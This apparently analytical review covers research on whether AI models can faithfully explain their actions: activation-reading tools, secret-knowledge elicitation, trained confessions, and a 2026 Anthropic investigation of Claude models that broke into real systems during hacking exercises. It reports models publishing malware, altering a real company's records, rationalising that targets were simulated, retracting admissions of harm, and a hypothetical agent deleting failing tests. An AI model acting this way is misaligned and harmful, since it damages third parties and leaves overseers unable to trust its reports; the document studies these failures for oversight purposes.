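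Šekrst and Geld find support for this in the original experiments, in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from descriptions one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim usually did more harm than deleting a false one, but deleting a false claim related to the text also did more harm than deleting an unrelated false one. Šekrst and Geld take this to mean that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the subject rather than whether it is true, and that deleting true claims does more harm because they tend to be the closest. All of these claims were about the text, so the experiment didn't test any claim about what an activation does.

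Šekrst and Geld accept that editing "reward" to "penalty" changed what the model did, which could be taken as evidence that the descriptions capture something about its reasons. But they say this evidence comes from changing the model's activations and watching its answers, not from the score. They also think the edit may have worked much like a new instruction saying that even numbers carried a penalty. In that case, the experiment shows that the activations affect the choice, but not that they represent a belief about rewards.

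Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They treat the descriptions as hypotheses, and in their case studies they look for other evidence before accepting one. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice fails in the most important case, when a deployed model has a hidden goal, because nobody has a record of the goal to compare the description with.

They are right about the score, but this last point seems too strong, because changing the activations doesn't require such a record. Šekrst and Geld themselves propose editing a claim about what an activation does, checking whether the reconstruction changes, and using the difference to test the claim on the model. Gurnee and colleagues did something similar in safety tests, where they sometimes found patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the activations. Removing those patterns could cause harmful behaviour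 that the model had not shown before, so the patterns were affecting what it did.

How to describe these internal patterns remains uncertain. A pattern for "fake" might represent a belief that the scene is a test, or just a response to artificial-looking text, and removing it could have the same effect either way. This problem also affects any internal evidence about Claude Mythos 5's stated belief that it was in a simulation.

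### What a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know which of a model's internal contents it can report. They looked for patterns of activations that make a model more likely to say a certain word, either immediately or later on. At each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would affect those in the final layer, and averaged the result over 1,000 varied prompts:

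J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

The model turns its final activations into scores for every word in its vocabulary by multiplying them by a fixed table of numbers, W. Leaving out a scaling step, the researchers can therefore read an earlier layer with

word scores = W J h

This method, called the Jacobian lens, averages over many prompts because almost anything might happen to affect the next word in a single prompt. If a pattern makes a word more likely across many different prompts, the model could put that pattern into words if the occasion arose. About 25 of these patterns are active at a time, and together they account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the activations.

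In one experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The model had settled on soccer, but when they replaced the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", it answered "rugby". This was unsurprising, since they had chosen these patterns for their effect on words. But the model's full representation of a concept contains much more than its word pattern, and they wanted to know whether swapping the rest would change the answer just as effectively.

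They therefore split the representations of many concepts into a part made up of word patterns and a remainder. The word-pattern part accounted for 6 to 7 per cent of the variation. Swapping it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the remainder, adjusted to the same size. When the researchers also held the word patterns fixed, so that the remainder couldn't influence them, the rate for the remainder fell to zero.

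The word patterns also matter when the model reasons without writing anything. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" along the way. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer to "6". Across 90 such questions, swapping the small part made up of word patterns changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of cases, while swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent. When the word patterns were held fixed, swapping the remainder worked in only 6 per cent. So for this kind of reasoning, the answer depends largely on contents that the model could report, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn its reasons by asking.

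But a lot of behaviour doesn't depend on those contents. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, which required keeping track of the number of characters in each line. The lens showed no numbers, and swapping the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't change where the model broke the line. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered "46", which the same swap changed to "65". Anthropic also reports in its summary of the research that a model can speak fluently, use correct grammar and recall simple facts without using the word patterns.

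If training had rewarded the coding agent for passing tests, it might delete failing ones as automatically as Sonnet breaks lines. It could then have an operative reason that it couldn't put into words, and any explanation it gave would have to come from something other than that reason. Gurnee and colleagues didn't test this, and deciding to delete a test may be more like answering a question about spiders than like breaking a line.

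The line-width experiment also shows that a model can sometimes report information that it had been using in another form. It does this when asked, but the timing of the question may matter too. In a related experiment, the researchers put the question before the passage, so the model could look for the answer as it read. The programmer asks after the deletion, so these results don't establish whether the agent could still recover the information it had used.

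The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, so it has no pattern for many longer words and phrases. Its readings are also mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The agent may therefore have been able to report a reason even if the programmer finds no trace of it in the readings.

Natural language autoencoders may have the opposite weakness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that some information can't be put into words. They mention models with an implanted backdoor, which makes them behave differently when a certain trigger appears. Such a model may be unable to describe its trigger, even though researchers can detect it by analysing the activations directly. A probe or a swap doesn't require the model to describe anything, but the programmer would have to suspect the trigger before she could test for it.

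## Declining to explain and being unable to explain

A programmer asks a coding agent why it deleted a test, and it replies, "I can't tell you." If the agent is hiding its reason, she might learn it by asking differently. If the agent can't know its reason, more questions will only get her a guess. If the company that runs the agent has forbidden it to answer, she needs to ask the company.

### What can prevent an explanation

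Here, a system has access to its reason if information about that reason can influence what it writes when someone asks why it acted. This doesn't require the system to be aware of anything.

An agent withholds its reason when it has access to that reason but something keeps it out of the answer. This could be an instruction, as when the agent deleted the test because of a confidential change to the refund rules, and its operator, the company that runs it, has told it not to mention the change. It could also be training. If developers penalised every reply that mentioned how they score the agent's work, the agent might never mention that it wanted a high score, even though nobody had told it not to. Or the agent might be trying to mislead the programmer, because she would restore the test if she knew the agent had deleted it only to get a pass.

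An agent may also be unable to explain an action because it has no access to the cause. If deleting failing tests has become as automatic for it as line breaks were for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the habit causes the deletion but doesn't affect what the agent says when asked why it did it.

Sometimes the agent has access to its reason but lacks adequate words for it. It might respond to a resemblance nobody has named between certain tests. If the programmer shows it ten tests, it can pick out the four it would delete, but when she asks what they have in common, it can only say that they look "stale". Similarly, people can recognise a friend's walk without being able to describe it.

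Finally, there may be no stable reason to report. Suppose the agent deletes the test in about half of its runs, sometimes after treating it as obsolete and sometimes just to make the test run pass. The question "Why do you delete failing tests?" then has no single true answer, though each deletion may have had a reason.

In all of these cases the agent can still answer fluently, and this is when it is most likely to mislead. A language model can write "I removed it because it covered the old refund rules" as easily as "I don't know", and the programmer will probably stop asking once she has read the explanation.

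The cases can also overlap. An agent might report one of its reasons and withhold another. Training that stops an agent from mentioning a reason might also weaken its access to that reason, until it can't report a reason it previously withheld.

### Why "I don't know" is weak evidence

Developers can train a model to say that it doesn't know something it does know. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Google model on 500 examples of users asking about subjects such as health and lifestyle. The answers always suited a woman in one version and a man in another. They also trained the model to deny knowing the user's gender. It then did well on new questions where the right advice depended on gender. But when a user asked directly about their gender, it wrote that it had no information about it and couldn't determine it from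 the conversation.

A model that really had no such information could write the same sentence. Suppose an agent withholding its reason would say "I don't know" 40 per cent of the time, and an agent without access to its reason would say it 50 per cent of the time. Hearing "I don't know" then raises the odds that the agent lacks access, rather than is withholding, by a factor of only 1.25.

Refusals are no more informative, because a model can refuse a whole class of questions without looking up any of the answers. Cywiński and colleagues think this often happened in their experiments. An agent trained to refuse all questions about its internal workings would refuse whether or not it had anything to hide. Silence has even more possible causes, including an instruction to keep replies short.

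The programmer therefore needs evidence beyond the reply. Three tests can provide some, and the table shows roughly what she should expect from each:

| The agent's situation | Does the answer change with audience, wording or incentive? | Can she recover the information another way? | Does training to report help with new decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It withholds its reason | Often, and the franker answers agree | Usually | Yes, perhaps after little training |
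| It has no access | Only as a guess would | Perhaps, from experiments or activations | Only if the training creates access |
| It has no adequate words | Little | Yes, by having it sort examples | Only if it learns suitable words |
| It has no stable reason | Yes, even when nothing else changes | Different attempts disagree | Little |

### Changing the audience, the wording or the incentive

The programmer can ask the agent again after changing who will read the answer, how she words the question, or what the agent stands to gain. Investigators of one 2026 incident tried this by telling Claude Mythos 5 that its answer was private. If the agent was withholding its reason and the change removes its motive to withhold it, the agent should give a more accurate answer.

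Chinese models that avoid politically sensitive subjects are a realistic case, because their developers trained them to do this for ordinary use rather than for an experiment. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. The models often refused, evaded the question or made false claims, but they sometimes answered correctly, so they had at least some of the information.

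The researchers also asked each model to judge the accuracy of its own earlier answers, presented as another model's work. The models did this nearly as well as an uncensored model. The researchers then asked the models directly whether they had said anything inaccurate or biased. The larger model still did well, though with more false alarms. The smaller one admitted to errors more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. Anyone relying on its confessions would have wrongly concluded that it couldn't tell which of its answers were false.

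But a change in the answer doesn't show that the new answer is true. A deferential model may tell each audience what that audience seems to expect, and a model that is guessing may guess differently when the wording changes. Casademunt and colleagues could recognise a more truthful answer because they had a checked list of more than 1,500 facts, but the programmer has no such list of the agent's reasons.

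Something other than incentives may also cause the change. The Qwen models became more truthful when the researchers put earlier, unrelated conversations in front of the question, which gave the models no new motive for honesty. The researchers suggest that a full context interferes with the trained habit of refusing. If the agent's answer never changes, the agent may have no access to its reason, or it may have learned to withhold the reason from everyone.

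Before drawing conclusions from a change in the answer, the programmer should find out how much it varies when she changes nothing. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) measured this in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* by asking each model 175 short questions, 20 times each. They chose questions with one clear reading and with either high stakes or an obviously good answer, because a consistent model might still give different answers to a question that was ambiguous or didn't matter to it. Some were about the model itself, such as whether it had any goals its developers hadn't intended.

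Another language model sorted the 20 answers into groups, putting answers in different groups if nobody could sincerely hold both. The score for a question is the entropy

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

where p_k is the proportion of answers in group k. If all 20 answers are compatible, H is 0. If they split evenly into two groups, H is 0.69, and if one answer differs from the other 19, H is 0.20. Raising e to the power H turns the score into an effective number of positions, which is 1 for complete agreement and 2 for an even split.

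The 16 mainstream models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, had an average H of 0.06, or about 1.06 positions per question. Models that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow material were much less consistent. One, trained to write insecure code without saying so, averaged 0.89, or about 2.4 positions. When the researchers asked it who it was, its 20 answers gave five incompatible identities. Asked about unintended goals, it said in one run that it wanted "maximum power and influence", and in another that it wanted to make the world a better place and sometimes had to break rules to do it.

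These contradictions show that a single self-report from such a model is nearly useless as evidence, but they don't prove that the model had no stable reason for acting as it did. A model might write insecure code for the same reason every time and invent a different explanation whenever someone asks. Graham and colleagues measured only the accounts, so an investigator would still need to experiment on the behaviour to tell whether the reasons also varied.

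Another of their examples suggests that some of these accounts aren't about the model. Researchers had trained a model on harmless-looking facts that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and it often claimed to be Hitler. Graham and colleagues found that it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked, "Who am I?" as when asked about itself.

Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model incoherent. When the researchers mixed ordinary material into the training data of two politically slanted models, the models became as consistent as the original. The insecure-code model had also lost 16 percentage points on a maths test, so general damage may explain some of its contradictions. Mainstream models had low incoherence scores, but Graham and colleagues used questions on which only glaring contradictions would count, and they say a low score doesn't show that a model is coherent.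 A coding agent could score low and still give a different reason for the deletion each time the programmer asks.

### Recovering the information another way

If the programmer can get the information from the agent without asking for it, the agent's "I don't know" looks less like ignorance. Cywiński and colleagues tested this on models whose secrets they knew. Besides the models that knew the user's gender, they trained some to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and another to follow a coded instruction without revealing its content. They built on work by Samuel Marks and colleagues, who had trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it.

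A smaller language model acted as the investigator. It was told what kind of secret to look for and had to guess the secret. Some of the methods changed only the text that the secretive model had to continue. With the best of these, the investigator guessed the gender and the coded instruction correctly more than 90 per cent of the time, although chance alone would give 50 per cent for gender. The same methods mostly failed with the secret word, apparently because training had strongly suppressed that particular English word.

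Methods that read the activations usually helped too, but less, and the secret word was again the hardest to recover. These methods could find the secret only when the model represented it while answering, and a model that refuses may not need to represent it. Finding nothing in the activations is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't know something, especially if the investigator recorded them during a refusal. It would be better to record them while the model is doing something that requires the information.

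A method's apparent success can also be misleading. In an earlier draft of the study, the researchers hadn't mixed enough unrelated conversation into the training, so two of the sets of models learned activation patterns biased towards their secrets. This made the activation methods look far more effective than they were. In the later version, the researchers checked for this by also applying the methods to the original models, which didn't have the secrets. The results gave the investigator no useful information, except about the coded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode.

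The test also has a more basic weakness, which is that recovering information from a model doesn't show that the model could have used it to answer the question. Even if the programmer finds the agent's reason in its activations, the agent may have had no way to report it. To show that the agent was withholding the reason, she would need to get it from what the agent writes, preferably in answer to a question close to the one it declined.

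The programmer's task is also much harder than the investigator's in these experiments. The gender investigator knew there was a secret and had two answers to choose from. The programmer doesn't know whether the agent is hiding anything, and there are countless possible reasons for what it did. Anthropic's AI investigator also had no set of answers to choose from when it looked for the planted motive in Claude Haiku 3.5, and it usually failed.

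### Training the system to report

An investigator can train a model to explain decisions whose reasons are already known, then test it on new decisions, as Plunkett and colleagues did with random preferences. If the model's reports improve, the training may have led it to report what it already could have reported, or it may have taught the model something new.

Suppose the programmer trains the agent on 200 deletions that she knows it made to get the tests to pass. The agent may learn to answer "I wanted the tests to pass" every time. It would be right about many new deletions, but only because she had taught it the usual reason. Testing the agent on new deletions made for various reasons would reveal this. But the test wouldn't rule out that the training had created a new link between the agent's decisions and its reports. Such a link would be useful in future, but it would mean that the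 agent's earlier "I don't know" was true.

The Chinese models provide unusually clear evidence that training can bring out facts a model had left out of its answers. Casademunt and colleagues trained them on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects, then pooled ten answers to each question. The smaller model's answers included 26 per cent of the facts on the list before training and 73 per cent after. The examples contained none of these facts, so the model must have learned them earlier.

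It is less clear that the model had learned to be honest. Training on ordinary conversations also made the models more truthful, so some of the improvement may have come from damage to the censorship. The models had also learned these facts about the world from text, whereas a model's reason for an action may never have been available to it in that form.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train a version of GPT-5 Thinking to admit its own misconduct. After the model answers a user, it receives a request for a "confession", a list of the instructions it should have followed and whether it followed them. A separate program rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the original answer. This is meant to remove the model's incentive to hide what it did.

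In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. It wrote in its confession that it hadn't met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess 4.4 per cent of the time. OpenAI defines this as a share of all answers, so the share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be about 9 per cent if the model broke instructions in half of its answers, but 44 per cent if it did so in a tenth. OpenAI says the model was very likely to confess when it misbehaved, which suggests that violations were common in these tests.

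OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or a mistake the model hadn't noticed. If that is right, most of the remaining errors come from inability, and a stronger incentive to be honest wouldn't fix them. OpenAI also deliberately used a weak judge. The model learned to exploit the judge in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate. OpenAI thinks this is because telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a consistent false story. It calls the work a small-scale proof of concept, and a more capable model might find inventing such a story easier.

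A confession also describes what the agent did, whereas the programmer asked why. The agent might tell her, "You asked me to fix the bug, and I deleted the test instead." This would be valuable if the agent had claimed to have fixed the bug, but it doesn't reveal whether the agent just wanted the tests to pass or thought the test was obsolete. Another model could often write the same confession from the transcript, without access to the agent's reasons.

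Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tried to get models to describe hidden habits that they don't normally report. They worked with versions of Qwen3-14B, each fine-tuned on a different set of examples. One switched to French when a rare marker appeared in the prompt, and another put a poisonous ingredient in fish recipes. For each model they first computed a pattern of activations that stood for what it had learned:

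v = average of [h(prompt from its training data) − h(ordinary prompt)]

Here h is the list of activations just before the model begins its reply. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to keep the model's activations close to v while it answers general questions about itself, such as whether there is anything unusual about its replies. These questions never mention the hidden habits. Other parts of the training keep the model writing normal English, since without them it might start replying in French instead of saying that it does.

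They compared this with an earlier method, Introspection Adapters, which trains a single adapter on many models with known habits and then attaches it to new ones. Each model answered 100 questions five times:

| Average over seven hidden habits and one control | Task-specific adapter | Earlier adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with at least one correct report in five replies | 66% | 39% |
| Replies that described a wrong behaviour | 29% | 59% |

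When the earlier adapter failed, the model still gave an answer. For two of the habits, including the switch to French, at least 99 per cent of its replies confidently described the wrong behaviour. The same adapter scored 100 per cent with a model that inserted French phrases into English text, but 10 per cent when Kutsyk and Zieliński retrained that habit with different settings. An investigator who saw only the replies would have had little warning that the method had stopped working.

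The new method is better but still unreliable. A question counts as a success if any of the five replies is right, and someone who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which one that is. The scores also come from a language model, and when independent raters checked its work, the reduction in wrong reports looked smaller, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7. Correct reports also often included an invented trigger. A model might correctly say that it switches to French but wrongly claim that a greeting in Spanish triggers the switch. Similarly, the programmer could learn that the agent deletes tests but get a false account of when it does so.

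The adapter's reports must have depended on what the model had learned, rather than simply repeating the training data. Kutsyk and Zieliński saved copies of the French-switching model at several stages of its fine-tuning and trained an adapter for each. The data were the same throughout, but the share of questions with a correct report rose from at most 8 per cent for the early copies, which had hardly learned the habit, to above 50 per cent once the habit was well established.

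Even so, this doesn't show that the models had been withholding anything. The adapter brings the pattern into the model's activations while it answers, and when the researchers used a random pattern instead, the correct reports disappeared. They suspect that a model normally gives stock descriptions of a helpful assistant, so the learned habit doesn't influence its answer. Under the definition used here, such a model lacked access until the adapter provided it. The results also fit the view that its assistant training had kept it from answering.

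Researchers fine-tuned all the models in this work for a purpose, except the censored ones. Graham and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning can make a model's accounts of itself unusually erratic, which is a reason for caution here. They didn't test these secret-keeping or self-reporting models, so it is uncertain how much this affects them.

### When the operator withholds the explanation

A company can withhold an explanation that its system could give or its engineers could work out. *How the machine ‘thinks’* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scoring. A company or state may keep the system secret, or the people affected may lack the technical knowledge to understand it. The third source is the scale and mathematics of machine learning, because of which even an expert with the complete code may be unable to explain a particular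 result in understandable terms.

Secrecy, a lack of technical knowledge, and the absence of any explanation need different remedies. A court can order a company to reveal what it knows, and a technical adviser can help someone understand it, but neither can produce an explanation that nobody has. Companies that sell language models can also make the system itself withhold information. When a coding agent tells a programmer "I can't discuss that", the reply may reflect its operator's policy rather than an inability to explain.

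In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered a case involving corporate secrecy. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit inadequate. Dun & Bradstreet told her that certain social and demographic data had received equal weight, but said that trade secrets exempted it from explaining further. The information it gave her also indicated that her credit was very good, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal. Like a fluent self-report, this information looked like an explanation but didn't account for the decision.

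The court held that EU data protection law gives people in her position a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. In the terms used for self-reports, this explanation has to be faithful. It also has to be concise and understandable, so a company can't comply by handing over a complicated formula or describing every step of the calculation.

The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company can find this out by changing the data and running the system again, even if nobody understands how the system works inside. If the system is a language model, the company shouldn't just ask it what would have changed its answer, because Mayne and colleagues found that models are often wrong about that.

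If the company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which checks the claim and decides how much the customer may see. National law can't set a general rule that excludes trade secrets from the right of access.

This right covers decisions made solely by automated processing of someone's personal data, with legal or similarly significant effects on that person. A decision to delete a software test wouldn't normally qualify, so the programmer would have to rely on her contract with the operator. The operator may not have the full record either, because the largest developers give their customers only a summary of their newest models' reasoning.

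## Investigations of real incidents in 2026

The example of the coding agent and its deleted test is invented. In 2026, investigators had to explain several cases in which real agents attacked companies and people. They read the transcripts, reran the models on edited versions, questioned the models, and examined their activations. In one case, the first published explanation relied on what the model had said it believed. The company that published that explanation withdrew it in September.

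### The conclusion Anthropic withdrew

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. The instructions described a fictional scenario and said the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a configuration error.

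The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. It decided to reach its target by publishing malicious software in a public repository that programmers worldwide use, and it spent most of its nearly 1,900 actions trying to get the software accepted. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that were checking new software for threats. One of them leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter the company's live database.

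Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that all this was happening on a simulated internet. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. In its September assessment, Anthropic says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated.

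The July conclusion relied on Mythos 5's chain of thought as evidence that the chain of thought was accurate. The conclusion still had some basis. The exercise did start inside a simulated network, so Mythos 5's belief was correct at first, and its chain of thought came before its actions and could have influenced them.

### Four explanations

Mythos 5 may have made a sincere mistake about whether the target was real, weighing the evidence fairly but reaching the wrong answer. Its reasoning may instead have been biased towards carrying on, so that it read the evidence selectively. It may have been indifferent to whether the target was real, in which case its talk of a simulation had little to do with what it did. Or each step towards the attack may have made the next one more likely.

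These explanations predict roughly different behaviour:

| Explanation | If the model sees hints that the target is real | If something states outright that the target is real |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere mistake | It attacks less as the hints get stronger | It stops |
| Biased reasoning | It explains the hints away and carries on | It probably stops |
| Indifference | It may accept the hints, but it carries on | It carries on |
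| Momentum | It carries on if it has already started | It may stop, then drift back |

More than one of these explanations can be true. Anthropic blames both biased reasoning and what it calls recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could do harm.

### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet. It showed separate copies of the model the output of each command from the run, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether the output pointed to a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79 per cent of the outputs as pointing to a real system. During the run itself, Mythos 5 clearly described the output as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1 per cent. It treated 72 per cent of the outputs as part of the simulation, and for the other 27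 per cent it did not address whether the system was real.

In one of those three cases, the AI system noted that a registration check "smells like the REAL internet". It next wrote that publishing the software on the real repository would be a real attack and not okay. It then decided it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated.

The gap between 79 and 1 per cent is strong evidence against a sincere mistake, but the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The copies were answering a direct question, while the original model was making remarks as it worked. The copies also hadn't seen the instructions saying there was no internet access, and someone who trusted those instructions and was reasoning fairly would give less weight to a single realistic output.

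Suppose the model starts out 95 per cent sure that it is in a simulation, which is odds of 19 to 1, and that each output it sees is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After one output, the odds still favour a simulation by 9.5 to 1. After ten, they favour the real internet by about 54 to 1, if the outputs are independent evidence. They may not be, because a very good simulation would look real every time. But a model that was relying on this possibility could have tested it, and Mythos 5 never did so systematically once it was on the real internet.

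Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model settled on its plan, it acknowledged that they might in about 88 per cent of its answers. By action 250 the figure was about 15 per cent, and it was near zero around action 1,400, when the model published the software. The model had seen far more evidence of the real internet by then, so fair reasoning should have led it to acknowledge the possibility more often.

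The rate later jumped back to about 40 per cent just after a compaction, in which the software replaces the earlier part of a long transcript with a summary to save space. The model's stated beliefs seem to have depended heavily on which text was in its context.

### What changed its actions

Anthropic also resampled Mythos 5 from two points in the transcript, one where it was still exploring and one where it was about to commit to its plan. The researchers added details to the preceding output to make the network look more real or more fake. At the later point, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent when the researchers added signs of the real internet. But it acted outside the test environment in about 45 per cent of runs whatever they added. At the earlier point, the added details made no clear difference to its actions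 either.

If the model attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made attacks less common. Even so, the model may have been sincerely mistaken, because a model can write that a target "might be real" while still thinking this unlikely. But it would then have gone ahead despite seeing some risk of attacking a stranger, which is close to what Anthropic means by recklessness.

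An outright statement had a much larger effect. When the researchers added a line saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never went on to publish the software by its original route. In 22 per cent of runs, it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead. A model that didn't care at all whether its target was real would have had no reason to do that, so Mythos 5 can't have been completely indifferent. It may still have been partly indifferent, holding back only when the evidence left no doubt that the target was real.

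Anthropic's other evidence of indifference is weaker. In five passages, Mythos 5 saw signs of the real internet and wrote that its plan would work either way. All five were about practical questions, where a careful engineer might write the same thing, and none came when Mythos 5 was considering a harmful action.

To test for momentum, the researchers inserted a message reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. They varied how many turns the model took between the reminder and the point where they measured its behaviour:

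| Turns between the reminder and the action | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One | 55% |
| Two | 45% |
| Three | 40% |
| No reminder at all | 0% |

Anthropic found the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied closely. It takes this to mean that a few turns of the model's own activity can override an instruction, and suspects that this momentum also contributed to the biased reasoning. But the explanation may simply be that recent text influences a model more than older text. Putting three turns of unrelated work between the reminder and the action could test this. The reminder was also about what the model was allowed to attack, so the result isn't direct evidence of whether it sincerely believed it was in a simulation.

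All these reruns kept the earlier part of the transcript, in which the model was often already misbehaving. Anthropic acknowledges that the model may have continued partly for that reason, so the rates don't show how often Mythos 5 would attack if it started the exercise from the beginning. In the longer reruns, another Claude model invented the output of each command and couldn't reproduce the original environment perfectly.

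### What it said when questioned

Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers to an ordinary follow-up question, and in 27 per cent when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with people. The effect is fairly small, and a deferential model might also take the offer of privacy as a hint that it should admit something.

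The model acknowledged harm slightly less often just after a dangerous action (13 per cent) than after a harmless one (17 per cent). This could be rationalisation, but the difference is too small to be strong evidence of it.

When Mythos 5 admitted some possibility of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56 per cent of these cases it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. When the researchers pointed out that it had said it wouldn't take this step against a real target, it replied that 5 per cent had been "a lazy hedge" and that the true figure was 1 to 2 per cent or less.

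Anthropic argues that when the model's answers contradict each other, at least one of them can't be an honest report of its beliefs. That doesn't seem to follow, because a model may have no settled belief and produce a new estimate each time someone asks. The revision is still suspicious, because the researchers had given the model no new evidence about the target and had only pointed out that its estimate didn't fit what it was doing.

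The model also often answered a general question such as "What's going on?" differently from a pointed one about whether it was connected to the real internet. An investigator who asked only one of these would have gotten a misleadingly simple picture.

### Weak evidence from inside the model

Anthropic used two tools to look for doubts that Mythos 5 didn't write down. One was a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into English descriptions. The other, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word.

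In sentences that called the environment simulated, the template lens found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of positions, although the model hadn't written any such words in those sentences. The figure for similar control text was 8.2 per cent. Mythos 5 explicitly mentioned a simulation in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19 per cent), the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the environment was real.

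Some of those descriptions may only reflect what was on the screen. The tool described one payment page as real while the model was calling it simulated. The page was in fact real, so the description doesn't necessarily show that the model secretly believed it was on the real internet.

The researchers also examined 2,430 answers in which the model said its actions were harmless. In 103 of them (4 per cent), the descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalising, for example "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this too could have a harmless explanation, since the model was writing an argument that would let it continue. Autoencoders can also produce false descriptions, and the template lens only scores single words. Anthropic reasonably calls the internal evidence inconclusive by itself.

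Language models did most of the marking in these experiments, and people couldn't check all of it, so Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage. It says it trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But both methods depend on the model reporting its reasons honestly, and relying on the chain of thought alone misled Anthropic in July.

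Biased reasoning accounts for more of these results than any other explanation, though Mythos 5 also seems to have given little weight to harm it considered merely possible. Nobody has shown that it knew its reasoning was biased, and Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

### Similar actions by other models

Claude Opus 4.7 also attacked a real company, but it knew the company was real. Its exercise concerned a fictional company. After failing to find the flag, it came across a real company with a nearly identical name, downloaded its user records and modified some of them. When Anthropic paused the run and asked, Opus 4.7 said 89 per cent of the time that the company was real, and 75 per cent of the time that it was authorised to access the system. It usually guessed that the organisers had made some arrangement with the company.

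Reruns with an edited transcript supported this account. With the unedited transcript, Opus 4.7 acted against the company in about 69 per cent of reruns. Adding a record showing that the business was years old left the rate at about 67 per cent, as expected if the model already thought the company was real. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read material and changed nothing. A firm note from the operator cut the rate to zero. An investigator would have learned little in this case from adding the same kind of hint that the company was real, because the attack depended on a belief about permission.

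That belief may have been sincere, but it was careless. In reruns of key moments, Opus 4.7 questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission only 1.5 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked who had authorised it to attack a real company, it conceded every time that nobody had. It could therefore work this out when prompted, but it may not have been aware of it during the attack.

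An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, reached the public internet while looking for its target, which had shut down automatically partway through the exercise. The model ran tests to check whether the internet was real and wrote about the results at great length. It concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet, then broke into another organisation's system.

This model was also biased in how it interpreted the evidence. It classified 31 per cent of its observations as signs of a real system, while a separate copy that saw them one at a time classified 66 per cent that way. But when the researchers questioned the model, it admitted at least some bias in every answer, and in 28 per cent of the answers it reversed its conclusion and said the internet was real.

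During the original run, the model eventually recognised the name of a real company and stopped. But when Anthropic reran it from that point for up to ten actions, it backed off only 5.5 per cent of the time. If the model had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had about a 68 per cent chance of stopping within 200. If the chances aren't independent, it might have carried on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

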